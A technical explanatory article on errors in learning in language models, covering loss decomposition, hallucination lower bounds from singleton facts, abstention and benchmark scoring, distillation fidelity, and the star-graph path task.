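# Errors in Learning: When a Trained Model Does Not Match Its Training Distribution

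## What a model is trained to copy and what it learns

OpenThinker3-1.5B is a small language model that learned to solve math problems by copying worked solutions from a larger model, QwQ-32B. On competition problems, the small model gets stuck repeating the same text far more often than QwQ-32B.

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, compared the two models and traced much of the difference to what they call errors in learning, which are mismatches between the distribution of text used in training and the distribution the model learned. The idea applies to any model that learns by imitating examples, not only to models that repeat themselves.

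### Predicting the next token

A language model takes a stretch of text, called the context, and returns a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word. For example, a model may receive DEEPSEEK as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, uses the context "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four words. The model in this example gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write a passage, a program picks one token, adds it to the context and runs the model again on the longer text, so each chosen token becomes part of the input for every later one.

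The model's probabilities depend on its parameters, which are the numbers inside a neural network (billions of them in a large model) that training adjusts. The training examples come from some process, such as people writing web pages or another model answering questions. The training distribution, p, gives the probability that this process produces each output in each context. For ordinary text, nobody can write p down, and we have only a sample from it. The learned model, q, gives the probabilities that the model assigns to the same outputs in the same contexts after training. Since both p and q depend on the context, q can match p closely after one piece of text and badly after another.

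During training, the model receives the beginning of a real passage and returns its probabilities for the next token. The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. At the next position, the model again receives the real text, regardless of what it predicted. Jurafsky and Martin call this teacher forcing. Because the model always receives real text, this method does not train it to continue from its own mistakes.

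### What the training loss measures

Training tries to lower a number, the cross-entropy loss. At a single position the loss is −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In natural logarithms, a token to which the model gave 0.44 costs 0.82, and one to which it gave 0.08 costs 2.53. Averaged over text drawn from the training distribution, the loss splits into two parts:

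E_p[−log q] = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The split comes from writing −log q as −log p + log(p/q) and averaging each term over p. The average of −log p is H(p), the entropy of the training distribution, which measures how unpredictable the text would remain for someone who knew p exactly. The average of log(p/q) is KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the extra loss from having q instead of p. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* that the divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

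Suppose that in an office's notices, the words "The meeting is on" are followed by "Monday" 70% of the time and "Tuesday" 30% of the time. The entropy at that point is 0.611. A model that gives each day a probability of one half has an average loss of 0.693, and the difference of 0.082 is the divergence. Better training could remove the divergence, but even a model with exactly the right 70–30 split would have an average loss of 0.611, because the context does not determine the day.

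The entropy is fixed only for a given context. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) attributes this entropy to information that bears on the output but is missing from the input. Pasting the office calendar into the context lowers the entropy without changing the model's parameters. Entropy also does not measure how often a perfect model would be wrong. Many different programs can meet the same specification, as Majumdar notes, so code has positive entropy as a string of tokens even when every version works.

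It is hard to tell from a training run how much of the loss is entropy and how much is divergence, because the loss is a single number and the entropy of real text is unknown. A loss of 2 could come from a poor model of predictable text or an excellent model of unpredictable text. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan and colleagues (2020) fitted a curve to the way loss falls as computing power grows. They used the level where the curve flattens out to estimate the entropy, and the loss above that level to approximate the divergence. This works only under assumptions about what would happen with unlimited data and computing power.

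The loss is also an average over positions. If q has a large error at one position in a thousand, adding one unit of loss there, the average rises by only 0.001. In a long piece of reasoning, everything else may depend on the step at that position.

### From probabilities to text

Decoding is the rule that turns the model's probabilities into an output. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable next token, so the same model with the same context always produces the same text. The usual alternative, sampling, draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. A setting called the temperature adjusts these probabilities, concentrating them on the most probable tokens when it is low and evening them out when it is high. In the four-word example from Jurafsky and Martin, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.95. At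 temperature 0, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

Decoding can make a model's output differ from its training text even when the model has learned the training distribution perfectly. If a model has learned the 70–30 split between Monday and Tuesday exactly, it will still write "Monday" every time under greedy decoding. Odd-looking output at low temperature therefore does not prove that q differs from p. Comparing two models is informative only if both use the same decoding rule.

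### Teachers, students and reasoning models

In distillation, a teacher model produces the training examples. It answers a large set of questions, and developers train the student on those answers with the same next-token loss. The training distribution p is the teacher's own distribution over answers, subject to the decoding settings and any later filtering. Distillation is unusually convenient for studying learning errors because researchers who can run the teacher can compute its probabilities at any step and compare them with the student's, which they cannot do for the people who wrote the web.

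The models in the opening example are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought, a sequence of intermediate steps, before answering. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example, in which models were asked how many times the letter D occurs in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-V3, which answered directly, returned 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled out the word, checked each letter and arrived at 1. On hard mathematics the chains are far longer and include false starts, backtracking and fresh attempts.

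A model can acquire this habit through reinforcement learning, in which a program checks its final answers and rewards the correct ones, or by copying the chains of a model that already has it. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten et al., 2025) used the second method to build the OpenThinker3 models. It collected questions in mathematics, programming and science and had QwQ-32B write out its reasoning and answers, often several times for the same question. An existing seven-billion-parameter model trained on the resulting 1.2 million examples scored 53% on the 2025 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition.

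They found that DeepSeek-R1 was a weaker teacher than QwQ-32B even though it scored higher on the target tests, so a teacher's own score is a poor guide to how much a student gains from its text. They also tried many methods for checking and discarding the teacher's answers, but none improved the student significantly.

### Errors in learning and other reasons for failure

An error in learning, or learning error, is any gap between the training distribution p and the learned model q, whatever its cause and whether or not it does harm. The cause may be a model too small to represent p, too few examples, or a training procedure that missed a better solution.

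The phrase is recent. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* first appeared in December 2025 and is in the proceedings of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Its authors issued a corrected version in October 2026, after a reader found that their small-scale experiments had failed to mask out filler tokens during training. Retraining the affected models changed some of the detailed observations but not the main conclusions. The error did not affect the measurements on existing reasoning models.

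Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) drew the distinction behind the phrase earlier, in *TruthfulQA*, when explaining why language models make false statements. Their first example was GPT-3, a model from 2020, which gave 14812 when asked for 1241 × 123. The correct product is 152,643. They attributed the error to GPT-3 not having learned its training distribution well enough. Kalai and colleagues consider the case where the training data contains no errors. A model whose distribution q equalled the training distribution p would make no errors, but matching p exactly would take a prohibitive amount of data, and they prove that well-trained models should still be expected to generate certain kinds of error. In that idealised setting, every false statement from the model is an error in learning, because p gives false statements no probability.

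Real training data, however, contains falsehoods, and these cause failures of their own. When Lin and colleagues asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 replied that you will have seven years of bad luck. People write this often enough to make it a likely continuation, so a model that repeats it may have learned p very well. The smallest version gave a true but unhelpful answer about mirrors being made of glass. A learning error can therefore make an answer truer if the model failed to learn a superstition. More training on the same text should reduce the multiplication errors, but it should not correct the answer about the mirror.

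In other cases the objective rewards the wrong thing. If an exam takes no marks off for wrong answers, a pupil does best to guess whenever unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers put language models in the same position, because nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A random guess at a stranger's birthday has about one chance in 365 of scoring a point, while "I don't know" is certain to score zero. A model tuned to do well under such grading will guess instead of answering "I don't know". Where training works by reward, there may be no set of examples that the model was meant to reproduce, and then comparing q with p does not describe what went wrong.

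A model may also meet inputs unlike its training data. Kalai and colleagues give the example of asking which is heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead. This question may be rare enough in training text that some models answer it wrongly. The loss averages over contexts in the training data, so training does little to shape q in contexts that are rare there. A model could have a very small average divergence from p and still behave erratically in those rare contexts.

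Telling these causes apart in a real failure takes judgement. Kalai and colleagues allow that unfamiliar input may have played some part when a model miscounted letters in "DEEPSEEK". They think a poor model is the likelier explanation, because a reasoning model with presumably similar training data counts the letters correctly. The repetition of popular falsehoods can also be explained in more than one way. Lin and colleagues blame the training objective, because it rewards a model for imitating text that contains them, but someone who wanted to keep the objective could equally blame the text.

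For the OpenThinker3 models, explanations other than learning errors are weaker than usual. The training text came from a teacher that rarely loops, so bad data is not the obvious cause. The students learned by imitation alone, without a separate reward that might have favoured repetition. Unfamiliar inputs are harder to rule out, because Guha and colleagues removed training questions that closely resembled their test problems. But the remaining questions still included a lot of mathematics of the same general sort. On such problems, a student with q equal to p, decoded in the same way as its teacher, would loop about as rarely as the teacher does. Pipis and colleagues conclude that learning errors are "a key cause" of the extra looping, so there may be other causes too.

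## Separating the sources of a learning error

Limited capacity, too few examples and incomplete training call for different remedies. Doubling a model's size, for example, will not enable it to learn a birthday that appears nowhere in its training text. In *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, Bottou and Bousquet split a model's extra loss into three parts, one for each cause. Their formula applies to any method that fits a function to examples, including next-token prediction.

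### Approximation, estimation and optimization error

Let L(q) be the average loss of a model q on new text from the training distribution p. Calculating L(q) exactly requires knowing p, so a training algorithm uses the average loss on its n training examples instead.

The formula compares the final model with two others that usually exist only on paper. One is q_F, the best model in the family F, which contains every model that the training algorithm could possibly produce. For a neural network, F has one member for each setting of the parameters. The other is q_n, the member of F with the lowest loss on the n training examples. With cross-entropy loss, the best possible predictor is p itself, and the formula becomes:

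L(q) − L(p) = [L(q_F) − L(p)] + [L(q_n) − L(q_F)] + [L(q) − L(q_n)]

The left-hand side is the divergence KL(p‖q), averaged over contexts. On the right, L(q_F) − L(p) is the approximation error, which would remain even with unlimited examples and perfect training. The estimation error, L(q_n) − L(q_F), comes from choosing parameters to fit a finite sample instead of p. The optimization error, L(q) − L(q_n), comes from ending training somewhere other than the best fit to the sample. Bottou and Bousquet also average each term over the random choice of training examples, because some samples lead to better models than others.

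Suppose that two contexts, A and B, are equally common and that the next token is always x or y. The probability of x is 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B. The entropy of the next token given the context is 0.325 nats (a nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms).

The next model ignores the context. Its one parameter, q(x), is the probability it always gives to x. Since x makes up half of all next tokens, the best value is 0.5. But x happens to make up 60% of the training sample, so the value that best fits the sample is 0.6. Training starts with q(x) at 0.9 and lowers it towards 0.6, but time runs out when it reaches 0.7.

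| Model | Probability of x after A | Probability of x after B | Loss on new text | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training distribution | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.325 | |
| Best model that ignores context | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.368 (approximation) |
| Best fit to the sample | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.714 | 0.020 (estimation) |
| Model when training stops | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.780 | 0.067 (optimization) |

The total excess is 0.455 nats, and about four fifths of it is approximation error. A larger sample and a longer training run could together remove only 0.087 nats. To remove the rest, the developers would need a model that takes the context into account.

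The size of a term in nats does not reliably predict its effect on the output. At q(x) = 0.5, the model gives x and y equal probability. The unrepresentative sample adds only 0.020 nats, but it makes x more likely than y, so under greedy decoding the model writes x every time, even after B, where x is right one time in ten. The average can also hide that the error falls in one context and rises in another. When q(x) goes from 0.6 to 0.7, the divergence after A falls from 0.226 to 0.116, while the divergence after B rises from 0.551 to 0.794.

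Approximation error and estimation error cannot be negative, because p has the lowest loss on new text of any predictor and q_F has the lowest of any model in the family. Optimization error can be negative, because q_n is the best model on the training examples and another model may do better on new text. Suppose that training in the example had started at 0.5 and stopped at 0.55. The loss on the sample would be 0.678, slightly above the minimum of 0.673, but the loss on new text would be 0.698, compared with 0.714 for q_n. The optimization error would be −0.015, because stopping early would keep the model from fully fitting an unrepresentative sample.

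### How the three parts trade off

Enlarging the family of models lowers the approximation error, because the best member of a larger family is at least as good. It also tends to raise the estimation error, because the same examples must determine more parameters. In the simplest result that Bottou and Bousquet use, the estimation error is at most a constant times √(d/n), where d is the number of parameters and n the number of examples. Keeping this bound the same when the number of parameters doubles requires twice as many examples. Bottou and Bousquet note that the bound is often pessimistic.

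Computing time also affects this tradeoff. In what Bottou and Bousquet call small-scale learning, examples are scarce and time is plentiful, so a developer can reduce the optimization error to almost nothing. In large-scale learning, the limit is time rather than examples, and a developer can do better by fitting the data less exactly in order to process more of it.

"The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning" compares gradient descent, which goes through all n training examples before each update of the parameters, with stochastic gradient descent, which updates them after every example. Stochastic gradient descent is the worse optimizer because it needs about ten times as many steps to come ten times closer to the lowest training loss, while gradient descent needs only a fixed number of extra steps. But each step of gradient descent takes longer as n grows. The total time for stochastic gradient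 descent does not depend on n, and it can reach the target loss before it has visited every example. For the same computing time, it gives a lower loss on new data.

These results hold for models that are linear in their parameters and for loss functions with a single minimum, but neural networks meet neither condition. The three-part formula requires neither condition, but nobody can evaluate its terms for a large language model because q_F and q_n are unknown.

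Researchers can hold some factors fixed and vary others. Pipis and colleagues measured looping in three sizes of Qwen model, all distilled from DeepSeek-R1. At low temperature, the 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 76% of its answers and the 32-billion-parameter model in 37%. They suggest that when models of different sizes learn from the same examples, the smaller ones may loop more because their capacity is limited. This remains uncertain because changing a model's size may also change the other two terms. A network can also fail to learn a task despite having enough parameters for it, as some of their small networks did on a path-finding puzzle.

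### What counts as an error in learning

Pipis and colleagues use the phrase "errors in learning" for the whole gap between p and q. They list limited capacity, failures of optimization and too little training among the things that make a step hard to learn, and write that "some errors are inevitable due to capacity". A narrower use would exclude any error that the model's size and the available examples made unavoidable. In the example with contexts A and B, the learning error would be 0.455 nats under the broad use and 0.067 nats under the narrow one.

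The narrow use has some merit. A model that ignores context and settles on q(x) = 0.5 has done as well as any such model can, so it seems odd to call the result an error. The narrow use also discourages people from blaming a training method for a mismatch caused by the model's limited size.

The narrow use depends on quantities that nobody can measure in a real model. To know which errors were unavoidable given the model's capacity, one would have to know the best setting of several billion parameters. Comparing a student with its teacher measures the whole gap between them, and a loop looks much the same whichever part of the gap caused it. The broad use is therefore more practical, as long as one names the part wherever the evidence identifies it. Pipis and colleagues rely on the distinction when they argue that today's models probably make more errors than they have to, which is a claim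 about only the avoidable part.

### Generating text and checking it

Of the sources of learning error in language models, estimation error has the most developed theory. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) derived a lower limit on how often a model will produce falsehoods after pretraining, the initial stage in which it learns to predict text. They define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood. The article, published in *Nature* in April 2026, revises their preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

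Their argument connects generating text with a yes-or-no task, deciding whether a given text is valid. They divide a finite set of plausible texts into the valid ones, V, and the errors, E. The training distribution p gives no probability to errors, but the learned model q may. The probability that a text sampled from q is an error is called err.

For the yes-or-no task, draw half of the items from p, so that they are valid, and pick the other half at random from E. Any language model can act as the classifier. Look up the probability that q gives to an item, and label the item valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors in the set. The share of items that end up with the wrong label is err_iiv ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). Then, for any q:

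err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The fraction |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, so it is small when errors far outnumber valid texts. The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration. To calculate it, we take all the texts to which q gives a probability above 1/|E| and add up their probabilities, first under q and then under p. The difference between the two totals is δ.

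The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately. An erroneous text above the threshold contributes 1/(2|E|) to err_iiv, because half of the test is drawn uniformly from the |E| errors. But q gives that text a probability of more than 1/|E|, so the text contributes more than twice as much to err.

Now suppose some valid texts are below the threshold, so the classifier rejects them. p gives these texts a total probability equal to twice their contribution to err_iiv. The total probability below the threshold differs by only δ between p and q, so q must place about as much there. Little of this can be on valid texts, because there are only |V| of them and q gives each at most 1/|E|. The rest must be on errors.

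A birthday example shows how tight the limit can be. Suppose a model has to give the birthdays of people who never appear in its training text, and it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each question has one valid answer and 364 wrong ones, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date has probability 1/365, just below the threshold, so the classifier rejects them all. It misclassifies every true date and none of the wrong ones, so err_iiv is one half. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The formula gives err ≥ 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

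The inequality also covers approximation error, because a family of models that cannot separate valid from invalid texts will have a high err_iiv however much data it gets. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with trigram models, a common design in the 1980s and 1990s, which predict each word from the two before it. Their two prompts are "She lost it and was completely out of…" and "He lost it and was completely out of…", which should end with "her mind" and "his mind". A trigram model must make the same prediction for both, since it uses only the words "out of", and if the two prompts are equally common it will be wrong at least half the time. The model that ignored contexts A and B had the same defect.

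### Facts that appear once

The most quoted result from this work concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Someone who has read enough English can spell a word they have never seen written, because spelling has regularities, but they can't work out a stranger's birthday from their name. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of them.

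In the proof, the model's errors fall on birthdays it has never seen. The proof uses the birthdays seen once only to estimate how many of these there are. The method goes back to Alan Turing. If one item is removed at random from a sample, it will be missing from the rest of the sample only if it occurred once. The share of items that occur once is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new.

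If a sample contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, with 800 about Albert Einstein and one about each of 200 other people, then a fifth of the statements are about someone who appears only once. About a fifth of the questions drawn from the same source will concern people who are not in the sample. A model could memorize all 201 birthdays and still have to guess on those questions. This estimate uses the share of statements that are about people who appear once, not the share of people who appear once, which is 200 out of 201.

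Formally, the theorem assumes that each question has one correct answer, picked at random from a fixed set of possible answers and independently of every other question. Let sr, the singleton rate, be the fraction of the N training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. For any training algorithm, with probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The term with N allows for an unlucky sample. With a million examples it is 0.118, so a singleton rate of 20% guarantees only that the error rate is at least about 8%, provided δ is zero. With a hundred million examples, the guaranteed minimum rises to 18%. The familiar statement that the error rate is at least the singleton rate is a good approximation for very large samples.

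The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* proves the theorem. The main step is that training cannot depend on the answer to a question that is not in the data, so we can imagine that the answer is picked after training. The classifier then does no better than chance on those questions, whatever probabilities the model gives. The supplement also describes an algorithm that memorizes every answer in the data and guesses evenly on all other questions. Its error rate is about sr, which is close to the limit, so the theorem cannot be made much stronger.

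These are estimation errors, not entropy. The training distribution p always gives the correct birthday, so someone who knew p would have no uncertainty. A model that gives the true date a probability of 1/365 has a divergence of ln 365, or about 5.9 nats, on that question. If a fifth of questions are of this kind, they add about 1.2 nats per answer on average. More training on the same text will not reduce this divergence.

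Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* and stressed that the result does not depend on the model's architecture or the quality of its data. The newer theorem also covers questions and the option of answering "I don't know".

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship in controlled simulations. The hallucination rate started near zero and rose roughly in a straight line with the share of monofacts (facts that appear once in the training data). They also deliberately made models less calibrated by giving extra weight to some training examples. Doing this for 312 examples, about 6% of the training set, halved the hallucination rate in some cases, even though it increased the models' divergence from the training distribution. A lower divergence therefore does not guarantee a more truthful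 model.

### When the limit applies

The theorem applies only when there is no pattern to learn. If a person's name or nationality narrows down the answer, a model can do better than guessing about people it has never read about. The theorem is also uninformative about widely repeated facts. Most country capitals appear many times in training text, so their singleton rate is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

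The other main condition is that δ is small. Kalai and colleagues give a reason to expect this after pretraining. They consider multiplying the probabilities of all texts above the threshold by a factor s, then rescaling all probabilities so that they still sum to 1. At s = 1, the loss changes with s at a rate of magnitude δ. If δ is not zero, a small change in s would lower the loss, so training has not reached a minimum. The argument assumes that the model is flexible enough to make roughly this adjustment.

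A small δ is a weak requirement, because a model that gives every text the same probability has a δ of zero but has learned nothing about the language. Some direct evidence exists on a related kind of calibration. The preprint by Kalai and colleagues reprints measurements that OpenAI made on GPT-4 with multiple-choice questions. The probabilities that GPT-4 gave to its answers matched how often they were right before reinforcement learning, but matched less well afterwards.

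The theorem also assumes that training examples and later questions come from the same source, and that there is only one way to write each fact. Kalai and colleagues call the first assumption unrealistic, and they expect error rates to be higher when either assumption fails.

### Abstaining

A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood, but it is badly calibrated, so it is consistent with the inequality. Suppose that people in the training data answer 90% of birthday questions with a date and the other 10% with "I don't know". The model puts all its probability on "I don't know", while p puts only 0.1 there, so δ is 0.9 and the lower limit drops to zero.

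Kalai and colleagues show that adding more examples of people admitting ignorance is not enough to solve the problem. In the example, a calibrated model given an unfamiliar name will still produce a date 90% of the time. It has copied how often the writers abstained, but they abstained when they themselves did not know the answer, so their abstentions don't indicate which answers the model lacks.

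Because err is the error rate of text sampled from q, choosing answers in a different way can change it. For an unfamiliar name, the model in the example gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.1 and each date about 0.0025. If it always produced its most probable complete answer, it would abstain whenever the name was new and give the right date otherwise. This would not contradict the inequality, because the answers it produced would no longer be calibrated. Real models choose one token at a time, though, and the opening "Her birthday is" may be more probable than "I don't know".

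Later stages of training can also teach a model to abstain. Whether developers want this depends partly on how they score models. Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined to answer the rest. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. Judged by accuracy alone, o4-mini is the better model, even though it made almost four times as many errors.

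Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, for instance that a wrong answer loses one point. They tested this in February 2026 on four models, using a simple method of reducing errors in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. When the question did not mention scoring, the method lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 71% to 61%, which gives developers a reason not to use it. In the other version, the question offered half credit for abstaining, which makes guessing worthwhile in the same cases as a one-point penalty for errors. The method then raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.55 on a scale where an error loses a point and an abstention scores zero. Kalai and colleagues also offered 75% and 90% credit for abstaining, which correspond to penalties of three and nine points. On those scales, all four models scored below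 zero without the method, so they would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" every time.

### Objections

Kalai and colleagues argue in their preprint that language models do not have to hallucinate. A program that answers from a database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to anything else, would never hallucinate. Kalai and Vempala's theorem applies to models that remain calibrated to their training text, as pretrained models tend to, and later training can break that calibration. Some writers have concluded that hallucination is inevitable. *Scientific American* ran a 2024 article headlined "AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating", and the title of Kalai and Vempala's paper could leave the same impression.

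The reply is correct, though the database program has little use. The preprint itself cites theoretical work finding that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text. A model that may decline to answer can easily avoid falsehoods, but doing so while still answering most questions is hard.

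Wei Xing, an academic who wrote about the preprint for *The Conversation*, accepted its mathematics but objected to its remedy. He argued that users want confident answers to any question, and that a model needs more computation to weigh its own uncertainty than to guess. He concluded that the business incentives behind consumer AI work against reducing hallucinations.

The SimpleQA experiment supports the point about cost, since its method calls the model three times for each question. It is also a partial answer to the point about users, because the model can make its best guess when the question states that only correct answers earn credit. The same model could therefore serve people who want a guess and people who would rather have none. However, Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely specify how sure they want a model to be. Xing's objection therefore counts against the proposal,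 but it doesn't affect the lower limit on errors.

Another possible reply is that a model no longer needs to have learned a fact, because a search can put it into the context. Kalai and colleagues agree that search reduces hallucinations, but they point out that a search sometimes finds nothing, and that a model which gains by guessing will then guess. Search also doesn't help much with slips such as miscounting the letters in a word.

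Kalai and colleagues also discuss invented references to books and articles, which models have often produced and which their theorem on rare facts does not explain. Authors and publishers advertise their work, so a typical title appears in many places, such as personal web pages, publication lists and other people's bibliographies. The singleton rate should therefore be low, and the theorem predicts few errors. They suggest that the model is at fault, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Their category of poor models includes both networks that cannot represent the facts and networks that could but ended training with a bad fit. In Bottou and Bousquet's terms, the invented references could be approximation error or optimization error, and the references alone are not enough to tell which.

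## When training misses a solution the model could represent

With invented references, nobody knows whether the network had enough capacity to store the titles accurately. Researchers can avoid this doubt by choosing a task they know the network can do, because they can write down parameters that solve it or find them with a different training method. The approximation error is then close to zero. If the trained model does badly even on its own training examples, a small sample doesn't explain the failure either, so the remaining error is optimization error.

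### Copying an identical network

*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) studied student image classifiers with exactly the same architecture as their teachers. A perfect solution therefore exists, because a student with the teacher's parameters would make the same predictions on every input. For each image, the student received the teacher's probabilities for all the classes and never saw the true label. The main measure of fidelity was agreement, the share of images for which both models gave the highest probability to the same class.

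In an easy case, a small teacher network learned to recognise handwritten digits from only 200 images and reached about 85% accuracy. An identical student network, trained on the teacher's answers for many thousands of other images, agreed with it on more than 99% of test images, including its mistakes. The student matched its teacher less closely when the researchers used ResNet-56, a deeper network, on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Agreement on new photographs stayed below 80%, even after they added 50,000 synthetic images to the student's training set.

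Stanton and colleagues then examined possible causes. Capacity could not be the main one, since student and teacher were identical. Enlarging the student also made little difference when the teacher was a group of several networks. A different family of networks gave similar results, so the architecture was not the cause. The problem also appeared on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, and on film reviews, so it was not specific to CIFAR-100.

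Another possibility was that the student matched its teacher on the training images, but that these images did not determine how it behaved on others. Stanton and colleagues call this a problem of identifiability, and it corresponds to estimation error. If so, more varied images should have helped a great deal, but they helped only slightly. With a teacher made of five networks, simple crops and flips of the training images gave 84.5% agreement on test images, and the best of the more elaborate methods gave 86%. Giving the student images that the teacher had never seen did not raise agreement above about 85%. Even these figures overstate how closely the student copied its particular teacher, because accurate classifiers tend to give the same answers. Students trained by a completely different teacher often agreed with the original one nearly as well.

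Finally, the researchers tested whether the student matched its teacher on the training images themselves. They used a smaller network, ResNet-20, and replaced one type of layer whose running statistics can make two networks with identical weights disagree. Student and teacher agreed on 78.95% of the training images after 300 passes through the data and 83.3% after 5,000. The last 4,000 passes added only about two percentage points. The longer run also dropped weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, so the extra time may not account for the whole gain. Adam, a popular alternative to the standard training algorithm, did worse.

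The student was therefore missing a solution that the researchers had in hand. To see how close it had to start, they mixed the teacher's final weights with random ones:

starting weights = λ × (teacher's weights) + (1 − λ) × (random weights)

λ sets how close the student's starting weights are to the teacher's, from random weights at λ = 0 to an exact copy at λ = 1. Up to λ = 0.25, training ended at a poor solution that disagreed with the teacher on many images. At λ = 0.375, the loss fell to its lowest possible value and agreement rose to nearly 100%. Plots of the loss showed two separate valleys, with the teacher's solution in one and the failed students in the other. Starting the student from the same random weights the teacher had started from did not help. Test agreement was 77.1%, compared with 77.2% from unrelated random weights.

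This is good evidence of optimization error because it rules out the alternatives in the same network and on the same data. The mismatch sometimes helped. When the teacher was a single network, some students classified new photographs more accurately than the teacher, and closer copying removed this advantage. The experiment dates from 2021 and concerns small image classifiers, so it doesn't show how common such failures are in language models or what keeps training from finding the better solution. Later experiments on next-token prediction have looked for specific obstacles.

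### A path with one hard step

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a task that looks trivial to a person. The task uses a star graph, which has a central node with d arms, each a chain of nodes labelled with random numbers. The prompt lists the connections in shuffled order, followed by the centre and the far end of one arm. The model must write out the path between them.

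In an example from Frydenlund (2024), *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, three arms lead out from node 4: 4–8–2–7, 4–9–1–3 and 4–5–10–6. If the goal is 7, the answer is 4, 8, 2, 7. The easy way to find it is to work backwards, since only node 2 leads to 7, only 8 leads to 2, and only 4 leads to 8. The prompt fully determines the answer, so the entropy is zero and any loss on this task is learning error.

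Under teacher forcing, the model always has the correct earlier nodes in its context. To predict the node after 8, it only has to find the connection that begins with 8 and copy the node at the other end. This rule works at every step after the first and does not use the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. The rule fails at the first step because d connections begin at the centre, and the model needs the goal to choose the right one.

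The experiment used three models, trained on 200,000 graphs of each shape. GPT-Mini is a small transformer that started from random weights, GPT-2 Large had already been trained on ordinary text, and Mamba has a different architecture. The table gives the percentage of new graphs for which each model wrote the whole path correctly. Each arm had five nodes, counting the centre.

| Arms | Random choice of arm | GPT-Mini | GPT-2 Large | Mamba | GPT-Mini, path written backwards |
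|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 49.8 | 48.9 | 48.5 | 99.7 |
| 5 | 20 | 19.1 | 19.4 | 20.2 | 100 |
| 10 | 10 | 8.1 | 10.3 | 9.3 | 99.8 |

All three models did about as well as someone who picks an arm at random and then follows it correctly. To test whether they were doing this, the researchers gave them a randomly chosen first node. The models followed that arm to its end at least 95% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. When the models had to write the path backwards, the copying rule worked at every step and the difficulty disappeared.

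A model that divides its probability evenly among five arms has a divergence of ln 5, or 1.61 nats, at the first node after the centre and zero at the next three. The average over these four nodes is only 0.40 nats, but the model still gets four out of five paths wrong.

### Why the first step stays hard

In principle, the training signal at the first step should eventually teach the model to trace the path. But Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the shortcut removes the help later steps could have given. Once the model predicts those later nodes correctly, their loss is close to zero and they contribute almost no gradient. The model can then learn how to trace an arm only from the first node, where a partly correct method doesn't reduce the loss. If the model traces back three connections correctly and gets the fourth wrong, its answer is no better than a guess.

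Bachmann and Nagarajan also trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first node, with no later nodes to copy, and it again scored at chance. The shortcut therefore hurts the model by leaving it with the harder problem of predicting the first node alone, rather than by pulling it away from the right answer.

Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *The Belief State Transformer*, proved that the remaining problem is at least as hard as computing parity, or deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even or odd number of ones. Their proof turns any such string into a star graph with two parallel rows of nodes, numbered 1 to n and −1 to −n. The centre connects to 1 and −1, and each bit in the string determines how one pair of nodes connects to the next. If the bit is 0, each node connects to the next node in its own row. If it is 1, each connects to the next node in the other row.

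The result is two arms, one ending at n and the other at −n. The arm that ends at n starts at 1 if the number of crossings is even and at −1 if it is odd. A model that can always output the first node on the path to n has therefore computed the parity of the string.

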